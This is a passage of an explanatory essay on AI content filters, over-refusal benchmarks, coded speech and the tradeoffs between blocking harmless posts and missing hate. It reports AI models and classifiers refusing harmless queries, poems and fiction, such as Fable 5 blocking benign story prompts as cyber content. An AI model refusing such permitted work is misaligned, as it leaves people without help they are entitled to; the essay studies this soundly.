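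Some current models still over-refuse often. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that accept audio, reports that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless queries that seemed dangerous and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because AOR-Bench deliberately chose deceptive cases. Describing the background in text lowered the average refusal rate, so context can help. But *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused more when a prompt invoked legal authority.

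Anthropic's low refusal rates also exclude blocks by the separate classifiers in its products. These classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. The company argues that starting with a very broad biology classifier let it release Fable 5 for other subjects weeks or months sooner. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model, so up to 5% did. The model itself refused only 0.59% of harmless test questions in the consumer app. A session can contain many requests, and some of the switches were presumably justified, but the model's refusal rate alone is clearly a poor measure of how often users are interrupted.

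### Harmless poems and fiction

Nobody seems to have measured how often filters block harmless poems. The nearest evidence is *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on analysing literature and language. Safety guardrails prevented Fable 5 from answering 47 of 2,131 question versions, or 2.2%. Three questions were blocked in every version. Each question had nearly ten versions on average, so those three probably account for more than half of the blocked versions. This suggests that something in a few questions, rather than literary language in general, set off the guardrails.

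For *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) asked models to help design interactive stories. Fable 5 blocked four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content", and blocked them again when the researchers repeated them. An image model also refused to draw a fictional map. These are real failures, but there are too few to estimate how often models wrongly block fiction.

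Developers can train models on harmless examples that sound dangerous. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a training set with 18 types of these examples, including violent idioms, political metaphors, satire and crimes by fictional characters. A model can also answer only part of a request. When Anthropic's testers asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, the model worked on the scene but left out the part that could cause harm outside the fiction.

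### People who need coded speech

Some people are safer if outsiders can't decode what they write. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* warns that many people use coded language to avoid censorship by authoritarian governments, and that marginalised groups may use it for their own safety. For example, a gay man who asked whether a stranger was "a friend of Dorothy" relied on the police not knowing the phrase.

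A tool that decodes hate speech could decode dissent with few changes. Llama 3.3 could explain most of an extremist forum's vocabulary when given ten posts per term, and could presumably do the same for a banned political movement. Some guard models take their rules from a written policy, so a government could replace "flag coded antisemitism" with "flag coded criticism of the party" without retraining the model. Moderators would also want models to catch more of the Chinese sound-alike insults that GPT-4o missed in Guo and colleagues' test, but that improvement would probably also expose political jokes like "river crab".

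A censor may also care less about false positives. Deleting 9,990 harmless posts to remove 900 harmful ones would drive users away from most platforms, but a government afraid of protests might accept that. If the police questioned the author of every flagged post, more than nine in ten of the people questioned would have written nothing the filter was meant to find.

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* urges researchers to reduce this risk but doesn't explain how. Researchers could publish the codes of hate groups but not those of people in danger. That would give limited protection, since a censor can collect its own examples and give them to an ordinary language model.

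### Should filters catch more or block less?

People who want filters to catch more coded abuse point to its victims. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* argues that detectors put targeted groups at risk when they miss hateful dog whistles. Sabadin and colleagues cite two cases in which weak moderation may have contributed to violence. An assessment commissioned by Facebook found that, before 2018, the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported that Meta failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Both cases concern hateful content in general, much of which may not have been coded.

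Others worry more that broad filters silence the people they are meant to protect. Chance and colleagues link Perspective's scores to Black users' reports of censoring themselves online. A glossary of codes can add to the problem, because hate groups sometimes take over their targets' words. "Goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jewish person, has become an antisemitic signal, and racists use "baby mama", which comes from African American English. A filter that flagged either word would also flag posts by many Jewish or Black people. These examples come from *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* itself, so the two sides partly agree.

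Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors occur because systems judge the words in a message instead of what the message does. They tested five systems on HateCheck sentences in 11 languages. The harmless sentences shared words or topics with hate speech, and the hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed |
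|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 4% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 15% | 43% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% | 9% | 29% | 63% |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 0.7% | 69% | 16% |

Ordinary posts would produce far fewer false positives than these look-alikes. The last three systems are also guard models for chatbots, so the test used them for a task outside their usual job. Two of the researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds online safety systems.

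In English, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless sentences and missed less hate than the smaller one, so a better model can partly help both the people wrongly blocked and the people targeted by hate. In Arabic, the larger model flagged fewer harmless sentences but missed more hate, which mostly shifts the harm from the first group to the second. Arabic speakers could also suffer from both errors at once. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi written in Latin letters.

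The large Qwen3Guard flagged 20% of the harmless sentences in that form of Hindi, its lowest rate in any language, but missed 77% of the hateful ones. Counting only false positives would make it look as if the model treated Hindi speakers best.

Changing a filter to block fewer harmless posts can also make it miss more harmful ones. Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy of ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimate of how likely a post was to break the rules also fell for derogatory uses, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. Accuracy scores can't determine whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, because that depends on how one weighs removing a joke between friends against leaving an insult online.

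### What appeals, warnings and human review can repair

Successful appeals can restore deleted posts and show developers where a filter goes wrong. But people can't appeal a decision they don't know about, such as a platform quietly showing a post to fewer people. A restored post may also come too late for someone who needed information about a clinic that week. And a dissident can't safely appeal by explaining what a coded post meant.

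Warnings solve part of this problem. Fable 5 notifies users when its biology or cybersecurity filters act, so a student can rephrase a question or use another tool, but the same warning helps an attacker work out what the filter detects. Anthropic also offers looser safeguards to life scientists who verify their identity, though that doesn't help an anonymous novelist.

Human reviewers can clear the harmless messages that a filter flags, if there are enough reviewers. In the opening example, the filter flags 10,890 of every million messages, and checking them at a minute each would take about 180 hours. The reviewers would still not see the 100 harmful messages that the filter missed.

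Reviewers may also repeat the filter's mistakes. In a 2022 study that Sabadin and colleagues describe, annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Telling reviewers a writer's likely dialect might help, as it did in the 2019 experiment. Hiring people from the affected communities should help too, although Chance and colleagues' annotators often disagreed with one another.

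Those annotators' decisions also depended on whether they imagined the author as a member of the group. A platform applying their judgement would need to know its users' race or sexuality, which is dangerous information to hold in some countries. Sabadin and colleagues give a similar example from child protection. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sister planning a surprise present. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to know who sent the message and read the rest of the conversation, and most conversations read this way would be private and innocent.
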